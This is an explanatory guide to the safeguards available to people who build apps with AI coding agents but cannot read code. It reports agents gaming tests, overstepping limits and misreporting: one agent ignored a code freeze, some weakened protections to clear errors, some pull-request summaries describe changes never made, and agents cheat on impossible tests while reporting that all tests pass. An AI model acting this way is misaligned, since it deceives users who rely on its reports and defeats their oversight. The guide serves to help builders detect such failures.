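# Safeguards for people who build software with AI and cannot read the code

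## How non-coders build software with AI, and what a safeguard can tell them

People who cannot program now build and publish working software by describing what they want to an AI model in ordinary language. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the usual name for this, vibe coding, in February 2025. He meant accepting the generated code and more or less forgetting about it. Lovable, which sells a vibe-coding service, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new apps a day in early 2026, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026).

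A builder is a person who makes software by instructing an AI and cannot read the resulting code. Because builders can't check the code by reading it, as a programmer could, they have to rely on safeguards such as a plan, a test, an automated scan, a rule that the platform applies, or a hired expert. The purpose of a safeguard is assurance, which is justified confidence that the app has some property. Builders also receive many messages stating that their app has a property, but such a message is much easier to produce than assurance.

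### From a request to a live app

Suppose the owner of a physiotherapy clinic asks a conversational app builder such as Bolt or Replit for a site where patients can book and pay for appointments. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that typically follow. The platform combines her request with the earlier conversation and any standing instructions. It adds only the project files that look relevant, because a whole project often exceeds the context window, the block of text a model can read at once. An AI model, called the generating model, then plans and writes the app's code. Software around the model carries out the commands it requests, such as installing ready-made packages, running the app or changing a database. A generating model with tools of this kind is called a coding agent. When a command fails,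 the error message goes back to the model, which tries again, and this loop can run many times before the owner sees anything. Finally, the app goes live.

An agent that works from a selection of files can leave a change half-finished. In one app that Deng and colleagues examined, the agent added an access check for a new group of server functions but left 11 older functions without it. They trace 110 of the 1,186 security flaws in their study to half-finished changes like this one.

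Jha and colleagues grade these systems by how much a person still approves, from level 0 (every suggested line) to level 5 (only the general policies that govern the agent). At level 2, a person approves each set of changes after comparing the old and new code side by side. At level 4, the person approves a finished outcome, such as a deployed app. The clinic owner is in effect at level 4 whatever her settings are, because she cannot read the code well enough to check the changes she approves.

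The app she gets has several parts. Browser code, or the front end, runs on the patient's own phone or laptop and draws the calendar and the buttons. Anyone who receives it can read it, alter it, or ignore it and send requests by hand. Server code, or the back end, runs on a computer outside the patient's control, so it can reject a request. The database keeps the lasting records of patients, bookings and payments. In many apps the browser code sends requests directly to the database, and rules inside the database, known as row-level security, then have to reject the unauthorized ones. Secret keys are long passwords that identify the app to outside services, such as a payment company. Anyone who holds one can act in the clinic's name. Hosting is the rented computer and web address that keep the app online. The live copy hosted there, which holds real patients' data, is called the production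 copy. The owner tries out changes on a development copy.

The owner looks at the app's screens, but most of the flaws are elsewhere. Of the flaws that Deng and colleagues confirmed, 53% were in server code, 36% in browser code and 11% in settings. The largest group was broken access control, where the app lets someone see or do something they shouldn't, and 77% of those flaws were in server code.

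### The clinic's four requirements

The owner wants the booking app to show patients only their own records, count a booking as paid only when the money has arrived, charge a fee for cancelling less than 24 hours ahead, and never lose a booking. She can learn something about each requirement by using the app herself, but more about some than others.

| Requirement | What the owner can try | What stays out of her sight |
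|---|---|---|
| Patients see only their own records | Log in as two test patients and compare what each can see | Whether a request sent by hand, without the app's screens, returns someone else's record |
| A booking counts as paid only when money has arrived | Pay for a test booking, then compare the app's list with the payment company's | Whether the app waits for word from the payment company or believes the patient's browser |
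| Late cancellation costs a fee | Cancel one booking 25 hours ahead and another 23 hours ahead | Odd cases, such as the night the clocks change |
| No booking is lost | Look for today's bookings on the calendar | Two patients taking one slot at the same second, a failed save, a later change that deletes records |

The cancellation fee is the only thing she can more or less check alone, because she can see the fee on the screen and knows what it should be. She can check payments against a good outside record, but only after they have happened. Her two test logins show that the screens work correctly, which is weak evidence about requests that never pass through a screen. Clicking through the app can't show that a booking will still exist next month.

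This matches what went wrong in real apps. Deng and colleagues attribute 55.5% of the flaws they studied to what they call hidden security rules, which are things a safe app must do but no user thinks to ask for, such as checking permissions on the server. Leaving these out often makes no visible difference. Trying the app by hand still catches some serious faults. One live app in their study looked up the user's email address and let the person in without checking a password, and a note in the code said that a password check should be added later. The builder could have found this fault by typing a wrong password.

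The clinic is invented, but *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a similar real project. A woman without programming experience built an app for managing school trips, a task she and her colleagues had at work. She wrote a specification, had Google AI Studio generate the app from it, tested the result and had the bugs corrected, all in Romanian. The tool made significant mistakes, but the finished app met her needs.

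### How builders check what they get

Some builders test less patiently. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by prompting, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. They recruited respondents through Prolific, an online research platform. Respondents mostly rated statements about their habits and opinions on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

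Non-developers, novices and professionals did not differ detectably in their views of AI-generated code, and all three groups tended to agree that it can look right but behave incorrectly. Non-developers agreed more than professionals that they ask the AI again when an error occurs instead of tracking it down (median answers of 4 and 3). They also agreed more that they sometimes give up on debugging because they cannot understand the code, with a median of 4 against 3 for novices and 2 for professionals. About 45% of professionals said they always check code before using it, and the only people who answered "never" were non-developers. Fawzy and colleagues describe this as a possible perception–action gap, in which awareness of the risk is common but the ability to respond to it comes with experience.

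The effects are small. When Fawzy and colleagues accounted, in a follow-up analysis, for how long people had used the tools and how many hours a week they spent vibe coding and coding without AI, group membership no longer predicted anything. People who coded more without AI checked more often and reprompted less. Almost half of the non-developers never code without AI, so they have little chance to get that practice.

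These habits are also self-reported. The median respondent in every group agreed with the statement "I test or review AI-generated code carefully before using it". For someone who cannot read code, this presumably means running it and looking at the result, and every group agreed just as readily that they usually run the code once to see if it works. The clinic owner is not typical of the sample, because only 31.5% of the non-developers had built web or mobile apps and 16.7% had used vibe coding for production work in their jobs.

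For *Building Software by Rolling the Dice*, Chou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) analysed 20 online videos, including seven building sessions with 254 prompts in about 16 hours. Two of the seven builders were not professional programmers. Some participants never looked at the code. Debugging felt to them like throwing dice, because a request for a repair might fix the fault, miss it or break something else. A person who cannot read the code can still paste the error message into the chat and ask for another try, as non-developers in the survey by Fawzy and colleagues tended to report doing.

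That loop can get an app running, but it only deals with faults that produce an error message. A booking marked as paid when no money has arrived produces none. The loop can also make an app less secure. Deng and colleagues trace 100 of the flaws they studied to repairs that removed a visible error by weakening a protection. In one case, the agent got around a login error by adding a second way to log in, with the credentials written into the code.

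Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers. Nine, working in their own field, reviewed every change. Three, working in unfamiliar areas, let the agent lead and did not necessarily read the code it wrote. They were still suspicious of its decisions, and between them they rejected packages it proposed installing and used a debugger, a tool for stepping through a running program, to find out why the code wasn't working properly. The clinic owner is in a similar position to these three, but she has no obvious substitute for either skill.

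### How often working code is insecure

Weak checking matters because generated code is not reliably secure. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this with functional tests, which check that the requested feature works, and security tests, which the model cannot see. Qwen 3.5 35B, a small open model, tried 420 tasks that asked for the server side of a web app from scratch. It wrote working code for 33.7% of them and code that was both working and secure for 18.5%, so about 45% of the working solutions were insecure. On 100 tasks that asked for a feature in an existing project, the rates were 58.3% and 13.3%, so more than three quarters of the working solutions were insecure. The benchmark designers picked tasks where it is easy to write insecure code. A request for patient logins might carry a similar risk, but a request for a new button colour would carry far less.

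Wang and colleagues then trained the model to write secure code, spot unstated security requirements and write tests for them. The best version produced working code on 51.0% of the from-scratch tasks and code that was also secure on 33.9%, so about a third of its working code was insecure. Training barely helped on the existing projects, where the most secure version produced secure code on 15.3% of tasks.

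They also studied GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, on tasks drawn from real projects. Its working solutions were more often secure when it had tested for the specific weakness in the task. Security testing in general was associated with slightly worse results, perhaps because harder tasks prompted more of it. A report that "security tests passed" therefore means little to a builder unless someone can tell her which weaknesses the tests covered.

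*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) also measured this, using BaxBench, a benchmark that runs real attacks against generated server code. When the request didn't mention security, attacks succeeded against 22 of the 73 working solutions (30%) from three runs of 28 tasks. Adding a reminder written to match the attacks reduced this to 9 of 58 (16%), but it also left fewer working solutions, and no clinic owner could write such a reminder.

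Deng and colleagues randomly sampled 200 of 984 live web apps with public code, all made almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable. AI auditors searched for flaws, and a flaw counted only if two human reviewers agreed that an attacker could exploit it. The researchers found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 apps (91%) and rated about two thirds of all the flaws high or critical. One of the apps, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large volume of customer information. The apps were built with whatever models the tools were using at the time, and some of their makers may well have been able to program.

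To test newer models, the researchers took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the mistake, and asked for the same feature again in a short, non-expert prompt. The flaw came back in 39.5% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of the three models, 25.7% with Terra, the middle model, and 26.2% with Sol, the strongest. Terra and Sol differ by only one run out of 210. The percentages don't measure how often models write insecure code in general, because the test used only cases where an agent had already made a mistake. They are still evidence against the idea that a better model will solve the problem by itself.

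Changing the wording of the prompt had more effect than moving from Terra to Sol. Telling Terra that the code should be ready for production cut the rate to 11.0%. A detailed prompt with technical instructions raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions literally and relied less on its own judgement. A builder who pastes in technical advice she does not understand may be making things worse.

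None of this covers the strongest models available in October 2026. OpenAI has a newer flagship than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen 3.5 35B dates from February and was small even then. The newest systems may do better, but for now a builder would be unwise to assume that code is safe because it works.

### Three questions for every safeguard

*Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes a project by one non-developer, who did about 80% of the work, and one developer. They used Google AI Studio with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent model. In every round, the tool's output stated that the code was verified, but the tool kept making errors, including some in the app's basic design. A builder can ask three questions about any safeguard without reading code, and these questions show why the tool's statements gave so little assurance.

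In that project, the claim that the code had been verified came from the same system that wrote it. The payment company's own list of money received is better evidence for the clinic's payments, because the model that wrote the code did not produce it.

Deng and colleagues saw an old flaw return in 434 runs. In 90 of those runs, there is a record of the agent acknowledging the risk, but nothing stopped it from delivering the insecure code. A limit is enforced outside the model when the generating model can neither persuade nor reconfigure the software or people that enforce it. According to Jha and colleagues, most of the defences that researchers have proposed rely on a model's judgement instead.

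A clinic owner can tell whether her software charges the right cancellation fee, because she set the fee, but she cannot judge whether a database rule keeps every stranger out of her patients' records. Even if the software enforces the rule perfectly, someone or something else has to decide whether it is the right rule.

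## Plans before a change and plain-language summaries after it

The clinic owner cannot read the code for her booking app, but she can read the plan that an app builder gives her before a change and the summary it gives her afterwards. The model that writes the code usually writes both, so neither is independent evidence about the app. But the plan lets her object to a design before the AI builds it, when the design is much easier to change.

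### From request to approved plan

Lovable separates planning from building in its project chat. The owner picks Plan mode and describes the change she wants, such as accounts for her patients. The agent reads the project's files and logs and often asks about her goals. If there is a clear change to propose, it writes a plan, which typically contains an overview, the main decisions and assumptions, the data the app will store, and the steps in order. She can rewrite the plan herself, or select a passage and describe how it should change.

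Then she chooses Approve or Skip. If she approves, the chat switches to Build mode, and the agent immediately starts work and continues until it completes the plan. The approved plan stays in the project as a dated file, so she can look up later what she agreed to.

After that one click, Lovable's agent can work on a single message for up to ten hours. By default it pauses once the message has cost 20 credits, but this only limits spending. If the owner is still at her desk, she can watch the steps, send corrections or stop the work.

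### Whether the agent has to wait

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which the program blocks edits to the code until the user approves a plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The agent can still read files and run commands to explore the project. Because a command can do more than read, the user or a second AI model must approve any command that is not on a list of harmless ones. Starting the session with the option to bypass permission checks removes both safeguards, leaving only the agent's instructions to prevent edits.

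On Replit, whether the agent waits before building can depend entirely on the user's instructions. Replit describes planning as part of the ordinary chat, with no separate mode. The agent may propose a plan unprompted, but users who want only a plan have to say so, and Replit advises them to ask the agent to plan first and wait. The design has changed more than once. Replit's *Plan Mode* describes a separate mode that switched to building when the user approved the plan, and another Replit help page describes a Plan toggle with buttons to revise the plan, cancel it or build it. Both pages promise that planning won't change the app's code or data, but neither explains whether the agent loses its editing tools while planning. Lovable promises that its Plan mode never modifies code, but also doesn't explain what enforces this.

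From outside, an agent that obeys an instruction to wait looks the same as one that software prevents from continuing. The difference matters when the agent disobeys, as one on Replit did when it ignored a code freeze, an order to change nothing. In the article *The VibeSec Reckoning*, Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy Thoughtworks call an instruction in a prompt a suggestion and an enforced check a gate.

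### What the owner can catch in a plan

Suppose the owner asks for patient accounts and the agent proposes these steps:

1. Add a page where patients sign up with an email address and a password.
2. Add patient login, with a link from the booking calendar.
3. Save every new booking under the patient's account.
4. Add a "My appointments" page.
5. Let patients post public reviews of their physiotherapist.

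She never asked for reviews, so she deletes step 5. Step 3 shows that the agent misunderstood how the clinic works, since many of her patients book by phone and will never have an account. She can catch both problems without knowing how to program, and she avoids paying to build the wrong feature and then to remove it.

The plan doesn't say who may read which records. A login only establishes who someone is, and a separate rule has to stop one patient from opening another's records. A developer would probably notice that this rule is missing, but the plan may look complete to the owner, who equates protection with a login. The agent might add the rule anyway, but she can't tell from the plan whether it will.

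She can find this gap by comparing the plan with her four requirements and noticing that no step limits patients to their own records. She can then add a step in her own words: patients may read and change only their own bookings, reception staff may read all bookings, and nobody else may read any. The comparison won't reveal rules she has never thought of.

The owner can learn more by asking what a planned change could break and which step is the riskiest, as Anthropic advises engineers to do, but she may have trouble judging the answers. Koul and colleagues were scaling up a prototype that a marketing colleague had built with AI when the AI recommended making its file storage public. When they challenged this, the AI replied that every company does it, and it offered a secure alternative only after they firmly refused. They also caught a proposal to give one of the app's service accounts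 far more access than the task required. A clinic owner could also have asked why the files had to be public, but she might have accepted the reply, which Koul and colleagues, as AI engineers, knew was a bad one.

A complete plan is still weak evidence about the code, because the agent can skip a step or carry it out badly. A plan that omits an access rule might even do harm if the agent follows it literally, as agents seem to have done with the detailed prompts in the tests by Deng and colleagues.

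Replit advises users to test the changed behaviour and compare it with the agreed plan. That works for the clinic's sign-up page and list of appointments, but much less well for the access rule, which the owner can test only through the app's own screens.

### Why approval prompts wear out

With a plan, the user makes one decision about a whole change, whereas an approval prompt covers a single action. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that would edit a file, run a command or reach the network, and waits for the user to approve or refuse. The pause is enforced outside the model that generates the code, so the model cannot skip it. But this safeguard depends on the user's judgment, and to the clinic owner a command that deletes temporary files looks much like one that deletes her bookings.

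Even people who understand the commands stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and the newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, since most of the actions are routine and should be approved.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people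 working on real projects. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces these prompts. Still, the decline within sessions is what one would expect if repetition itself wears people down.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This suggests that people read plans, which are less frequent and written in ordinary language. Users also choose "No, keep planning" to ask for a small revision, so a rejected plan was not necessarily a bad one.

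Permission prompts also lose their effect when users switch them off. If Claude Code keeps prompting for similar actions, it offers to add a rule that stops those prompts. A rule has to be broad to prevent many interruptions, so a user who is tired of approving one Python program may allow every Python program. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

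UpGuard (2026), a security company, examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It found that:

- 22.2% let the agent delete files without asking
- 19.7% let it send code changes to an online repository without asking
- 14.5% let it run any Python program
- 1.1% contained a rule forbidding anything at all

These figures do not fully support the title of UpGuard's follow-up press release from February, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026). UpGuard counted files, and one developer can have several. Developers normally keep such files out of public projects, so the ones who published them may be less careful than most. Permission to delete files is also narrower than unrestricted access, although permission to run any Python program comes close to it. The files record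 what agents were allowed to do, and UpGuard did not measure how often harm resulted. It also did not study people who cannot code. This is a guess, but they might grant even more permissions, since they have less basis for refusing.

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a separate AI model that reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It is now the default on the company's Pro, Max and Team plans. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not asked for. An AI model graded the sessions, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the difference may have other causes.

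For someone who cannot judge a command, auto mode is probably better than clicking yes. But it deals with dangerous actions by the agent, and most of the clinic's worries are about the finished app. Code that charges the wrong cancellation fee or shows one patient's records to another would probably pass as an ordinary edit.

### Where summaries come from and how often they mislead

When the agent finishes, it usually posts a short summary of what it did. The model that wrote the code also writes the summary, because its context window already contains the request, the plan, the files it opened and the results of its commands. A different model would have to read all of that again, which takes extra time and money. But any misunderstanding the first model had carries over into its summary. If it has taken "paid" to mean that the patient pressed the pay button, it will report that the app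 now records payments correctly.

The summary can also describe work that the agent never did. The best measurements of this come from pull requests that coding agents submit to software projects on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed set of changes with a description that helps the people running the project decide whether to accept it. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code changes in 23,247 pull requests from five agents.

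The researchers gave each description a score between 0 and 1. The score depended 40% on whether the kinds of file the description mentioned, such as tests, had changed, 30% on whether its length suited the amount of changed code, and 30% on whether its wording fitted the type of task. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch. They chose this threshold using 600 pull requests that two of them had labelled by hand.

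Serious mismatches made up 1.7% of the total, or 406 pull requests. The rate was 0.4% for the agent Devin, 0.8% for OpenAI Codex, 0.9% for Claude Code (only two cases out of 220), 4.5% for Cursor and 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The overall rate may well be too low. The score missed about 45% of the mismatches that the researchers had found by hand, and it counted partial mismatches as matches, although about a quarter of its alarms were false. All the pull requests are older than the current models, which may do better or worse.

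Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all. The most common fault, found in 45.4%, was describing changes that the agent had not made. 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were incomplete or consisted of stock text. Omissions may be the worst of these faults for the clinic owner, because she can check the screen for a promised feature but has no reason to look for a change she wasn't told about.

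Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches and 80.0% of the others. This gap may not mean that people notice bad descriptions, because most of the mismatches came from Copilot, and maintainers accepted only 8 of its 234 mismatched pull requests. For the other four agents together, they accepted 107 of 172, or 62%, calculated from the paper's figures. Some of those mismatches were presumably harmless. But most of the people who accepted them could presumably read code, and the clinic owner is less likely to spot the harmful ones.

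Even a low mismatch rate would not resolve her main worry, because the summary "Added patient login with email and password" could accurately describe an app in which every patient can read every record.

### Getting more out of a summary

Summaries are still worth reading because they can show that the agent did more than the owner asked. If she requested a new button colour and the summary mentions a change to the payment page, she knows to stop and ask why. Summaries also help her ask about details she would probably not have known were important. For example, if a summary states that a booking changes to "paid" when the patient returns to the clinic's site after paying, she can ask what happens if the patient closes the browser first, or opens the return page without paying.

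A list of changed files computed by the platform is stronger evidence of what changed than the model's summary. Software can produce this list by comparing the project before and after the work, so it includes changed files that the model's summary omits. Lovable's Details view has one tab that lists every step the agent took and another that shows the resulting file changes.

The list is harder for a non-coder to use, but she can still check some things. Gong and colleagues suggest quick checks that don't require reading the code in detail: whether the set of changes is empty, whether the description seems too short for the amount of code changed, and whether it contains stock phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". The clinic owner can also look for file names unrelated to her request. If she asked for a different button colour and a file called "payments" was changed, she can ask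 for an explanation, or undo the edit and make a narrower request.

These checks will raise some false alarms, since a legitimate change can touch many files and she can't tell what a file does from a name like "utils". They will also miss some problems. Deleting one line from a file she expected to change can remove an access rule, and a command that alters the live database directly may not show up in the list of files.

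## Tests written by the AI

A test runs the app, while a plan or a summary only describes it. An automated test consists of an input, an action and an expected result. In the clinic's app, the input could be a booking for Tuesday at 15:00, the action a cancellation that morning, and the expected result a £20 fee. Software performs the action, and the test passes if the outcome matches the expected result. An app's tests are together called its test suite.

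A test is better evidence than a summary, but the agent that wrote the app usually writes the tests too, including the expected results.

### The kinds of tests on offer

Small code tests check one rule at a time without opening the app's screens. According to Lovable's *Test and verify your app*, the agent writes one without being asked whenever it adds or changes a rule, such as a price, a limit, a date or a permission. It runs the tests that cover a change before reporting the work as done. However, Lovable tests edge functions only on request. These are pieces of server code that an app may use for jobs such as processing payments, so the clinic owner should ask for tests of the payment code.

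In a browser test, an agent opens the whole app and uses it as a visitor would. Replit's *App Testing* describes an agent that, once the owner has switched the feature on, decides when enough has changed to justify a test. It then clicks through the app and fills in forms with invented data while the owner watches. If it gets stuck, for example at a login to an outside account, it offers her the controls. If she doesn't respond within ten minutes, it skips that step, or ends the test if it can't continue without her. Afterwards the agent analyses the results, posts a summary and repairs the problems it found.

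The agent therefore both chooses what to test and judges the result. If the tests miss something, Replit advises users to describe the app in more detail and name the most important tasks. The clinic owner could name booking, paying and cancelling.

A browser test also can't check everything. Pest's *Agent Browser*, the documentation of a rival kind of testing tool, points out that an agent working only through the browser can confirm that a page appeared, but not that the app wrote the order to the database or queued the email. The results also depend on whose account the agent uses. According to Lovable's *Browser testing*, the agent tests as whichever user is signed in to the preview. If nobody is signed in and the app has several users, it uses the account with the owner's email address unless she names another. At the clinic that is probably a staff account, which is supposed to see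 every booking, so the test wouldn't show what patients can see. She should ask the agent to test as a patient.

A regression test is a test that someone keeps and reruns after later changes to check whether they broke something that used to work. Base44, another conversational app builder, describes a version for non-coders in *Testing your app's flows*. The app's owner can describe a task in ordinary language, save it as a browser test and rerun it. The platform marks a result as outdated when the app's code has changed since the last run. It doesn't yet run tests on a schedule, so the owner has to remember to rerun them. The testing agent can sign in to the app, but it can't test the login process itself.

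### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a test's result is right or wrong. A crash is easy to recognise as wrong, but recognising a wrong fee requires knowing the clinic's rules. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a reliable source for the expected results.

Suppose the owner asks for a fee when patients cancel less than 24 hours ahead, and the AI interprets this as a fee for cancelling on the day of the appointment. It writes both the code and the tests from that interpretation. One test takes an appointment on Tuesday at 15:00, cancels it on Monday at 18:00 and expects no fee. The app charges no fee, so the test passes, although the patient gave only 21 hours' notice and should have paid. The other tests pass too, and the AI truthfully reports that all tests passed.

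Patients are unlikely to complain about a fee they weren't charged, so the clinic could lose money for months before anyone noticed. Rerunning the tests wouldn't help, and neither would adding fifty more based on the same interpretation.

### A test the owner can write herself

For this rule, the owner is a better oracle than the model because she decided what the rule is. She can write the test as a table, without any code:

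| Appointment | Patient cancels | Notice | Expected fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 13 October 2026, 15:00 | Monday 12 October, 14:00 | 25 hours | None |
| Tuesday 13 October 2026, 15:00 | Monday 12 October, 15:00 | Exactly 24 hours | None |
| Tuesday 13 October 2026, 15:00 | Monday 12 October, 16:00 | 23 hours | £20 |
| Tuesday 13 October 2026, 15:00 | Tuesday 13 October, 09:00 | 6 hours | £20 |

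Only the 23-hour case exposes the model's mistake, because the other three give the same result under both readings. Cases close to the point where the rule changes are therefore worth choosing.

Writing the cases down also forces her to settle questions she may never have considered. In Britain, for example, the clocks go back early on Sunday 25 October 2026. If a patient cancels a Sunday 10:00 appointment at 10:30 on Saturday, the two clock times are 23 and a half hours apart, but 24 and a half hours will pass between them. Either count is defensible. If she doesn't specify which to use, the model will write code that uses one of them without her having chosen it.

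She should give the agent this table before it writes the code, and ask it to turn every row into a test without changing the expected fees. A small code test can use any date and time as input. A browser test normally uses the current time, so she would have it book a slot 23 hours away and cancel it. On Base44 she can save that as a scenario. The platform also offers to have an AI improve her description. If she accepts, she should check that the new version still includes the times and the fee.

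This method works only for rules she knows. She couldn't write such a table for the hidden security rules behind more than half of the flaws that Deng and colleagues studied.

### Whether model-written tests find faults

The clinic's misread rule is a made-up example, but researchers have measured the same effect. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models solve programming exercises and kept the wrong solutions, except those whose faults were too easy to find. When a model wrote tests in the same conversation, after the faulty code, the tests found about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% when it wrote them in a fresh conversation from the task description alone.

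When a model could see the code, adding the task description improved fault detection by only 1.9 percentage points, because the model relied so heavily on the code. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests didn't close the gap. On one set of exercises, even deliberately vague descriptions led to better tests than the code did. So the clinic owner should ask for tests before the code exists, or in a new chat that contains only her rules. An agent that can open the project's files may still read the code, so she should tell it not to. However, even the better method missed three quarters of the faults, and the models were fairly small.

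*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) examines why such tests fail. It distinguishes between triggering and detecting a fault. A test triggers a fault when it runs the code in a way that produces a wrong result, and detects the fault if it also treats that result as wrong. Model-written tests triggered about a third of the faults but detected only 1–2%. The Monday 18:00 test likewise makes the app produce the wrong fee and then accepts it. When the researchers hid the faulty code and had a model rewrite the expected results from the task description, detection rose by only about 6.6 percentage points on average.

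These very low rates apply to hard faults. The researchers first removed almost 60% of the faulty programs because nearly any test would have exposed them, then took the hardest remaining fault for each task. Model-written tests may therefore be quite good at catching the obvious faults that a builder would otherwise run into the first time she used the program.

Mutation testing is another way to judge a test suite. Someone plants small faults in the code, such as changing "less than" to "more than", and runs the tests. If no test fails, the suite has a gap. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three large open-source projects. They kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed but another test could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then wrote regression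 tests from the faulty code.

Depending on the project, 2.4% to 4.8% of these tests revealed the planted fault. Another 8% to 17% enforced it, meaning they passed on the faulty code and would fail once someone corrected it. Most of the others passed on both versions or failed on both, so they gave no information about the fault. In practice the results would be worse, because typical test generators discard or rewrite any test that fails on the current code, and those are the tests that could have revealed the fault. Between 83% and 91% of the tests that enforced faults still did so at the end of the project history that Charoosaei and colleagues followed.

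The owner can try a crude mutation test herself. She asks the agent to change the notice period from 24 hours to 12 on the development copy, run the existing tests without editing them, and then undo the change. If every test still passes, the tests don't properly check the notice period. If a test fails, it depends on the notice period, but the fee it expects could still be wrong.

### Passing the tests without meeting the request

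An agent that has to make tests pass may do so without building what the user asked for. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written specification. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, so an agent could pass only by violating it. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks when one expected result was wrong and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short exercises with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%.

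The problem has persisted since GPT-5. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. Across three models, only 72 of 264 cheating attempts (27%) clearly explained the conflict to the user. When a model cheats this way, its report that all tests pass is literally true, which makes it especially misleading to someone who can't read the code.

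Impossible tasks don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for unearned passes on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real projects. It classed 68% of the passes by GPT-5.6 Sol as violations, but none of those by GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer flagship. For Anthropic's models, the rate was 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for its successor, Fable 5.1. On a different benchmark, both Fable models had rates below 1%. The newer versions look much better, but a builder often doesn't know which model her platform uses, and she can't predict from these figures how the next one will behave.

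Instructions reduce cheating to some extent. Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 to stop and explain if a test was wrong, which reduced its cheating from 92% to 1% on short exercises with contradictory tests. On tasks from real projects, a similar instruction reduced it only from 66% to 54%. Giving the agent a formal way to stop and ask for a human lowered that rate to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. The owner can at least tell her agent to stop and ask whenever a test conflicts with her rules.

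Hiding the tests from agents reduced cheating to almost nothing but also made them worse at legitimate tasks. The owner can use the same idea by giving the agent most of her test cases and keeping a few to try herself.

The best tests to keep back from the AI are those that combine several features. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tests for each feature of a program and kept back tests that used those features together. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points in programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points in those over 25,000 lines. Stronger models had smaller gaps. *SpecBench* calls the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it may come from agents that honestly tried but failed to make the features work together. Either way, the clinic would have a broken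 app. The owner could keep back a case in which a patient pays, cancels late and then books the same slot again.

### What a passing suite supports

If the platform really ran the tests, a passing suite shows that the program gave the expected results in the cases tested. It is little evidence that other cases work. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a model tried to put a fault into correct programs without making any of their existing tests fail. It succeeded in 87.7% of attempts on one set of exercises and 79.1% on another.

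The number of tests is a poor guide as well. In the experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests with one method as it did from the description alone, but those tests found fewer faults. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is not much help either. The suites usually ran more than 95% of the lines and still missed most of the faults. The owner therefore learns less from "forty tests passed" than from a list of the forty cases with their expected results, which she can compare with her own rules.

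Tests that the model wrote from the code can still catch later breakage. If the cancellation fee is correct today, a test that records the current behaviour will fail when an unrelated change breaks the fee calculation next month. This matters because agents often break one thing while repairing another, and the owner won't try every feature again after every change.

Asking for a test is particularly useful when the AI fixes a bug. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) gave a model descriptions of known bugs and their fixes, and its tests caught 20 of 29 bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 5. The comparison favours the model because people wrote the older tests without those bugs in mind. Still, the result suggests that a model can usually write a test that catches a known bug if it comes back.

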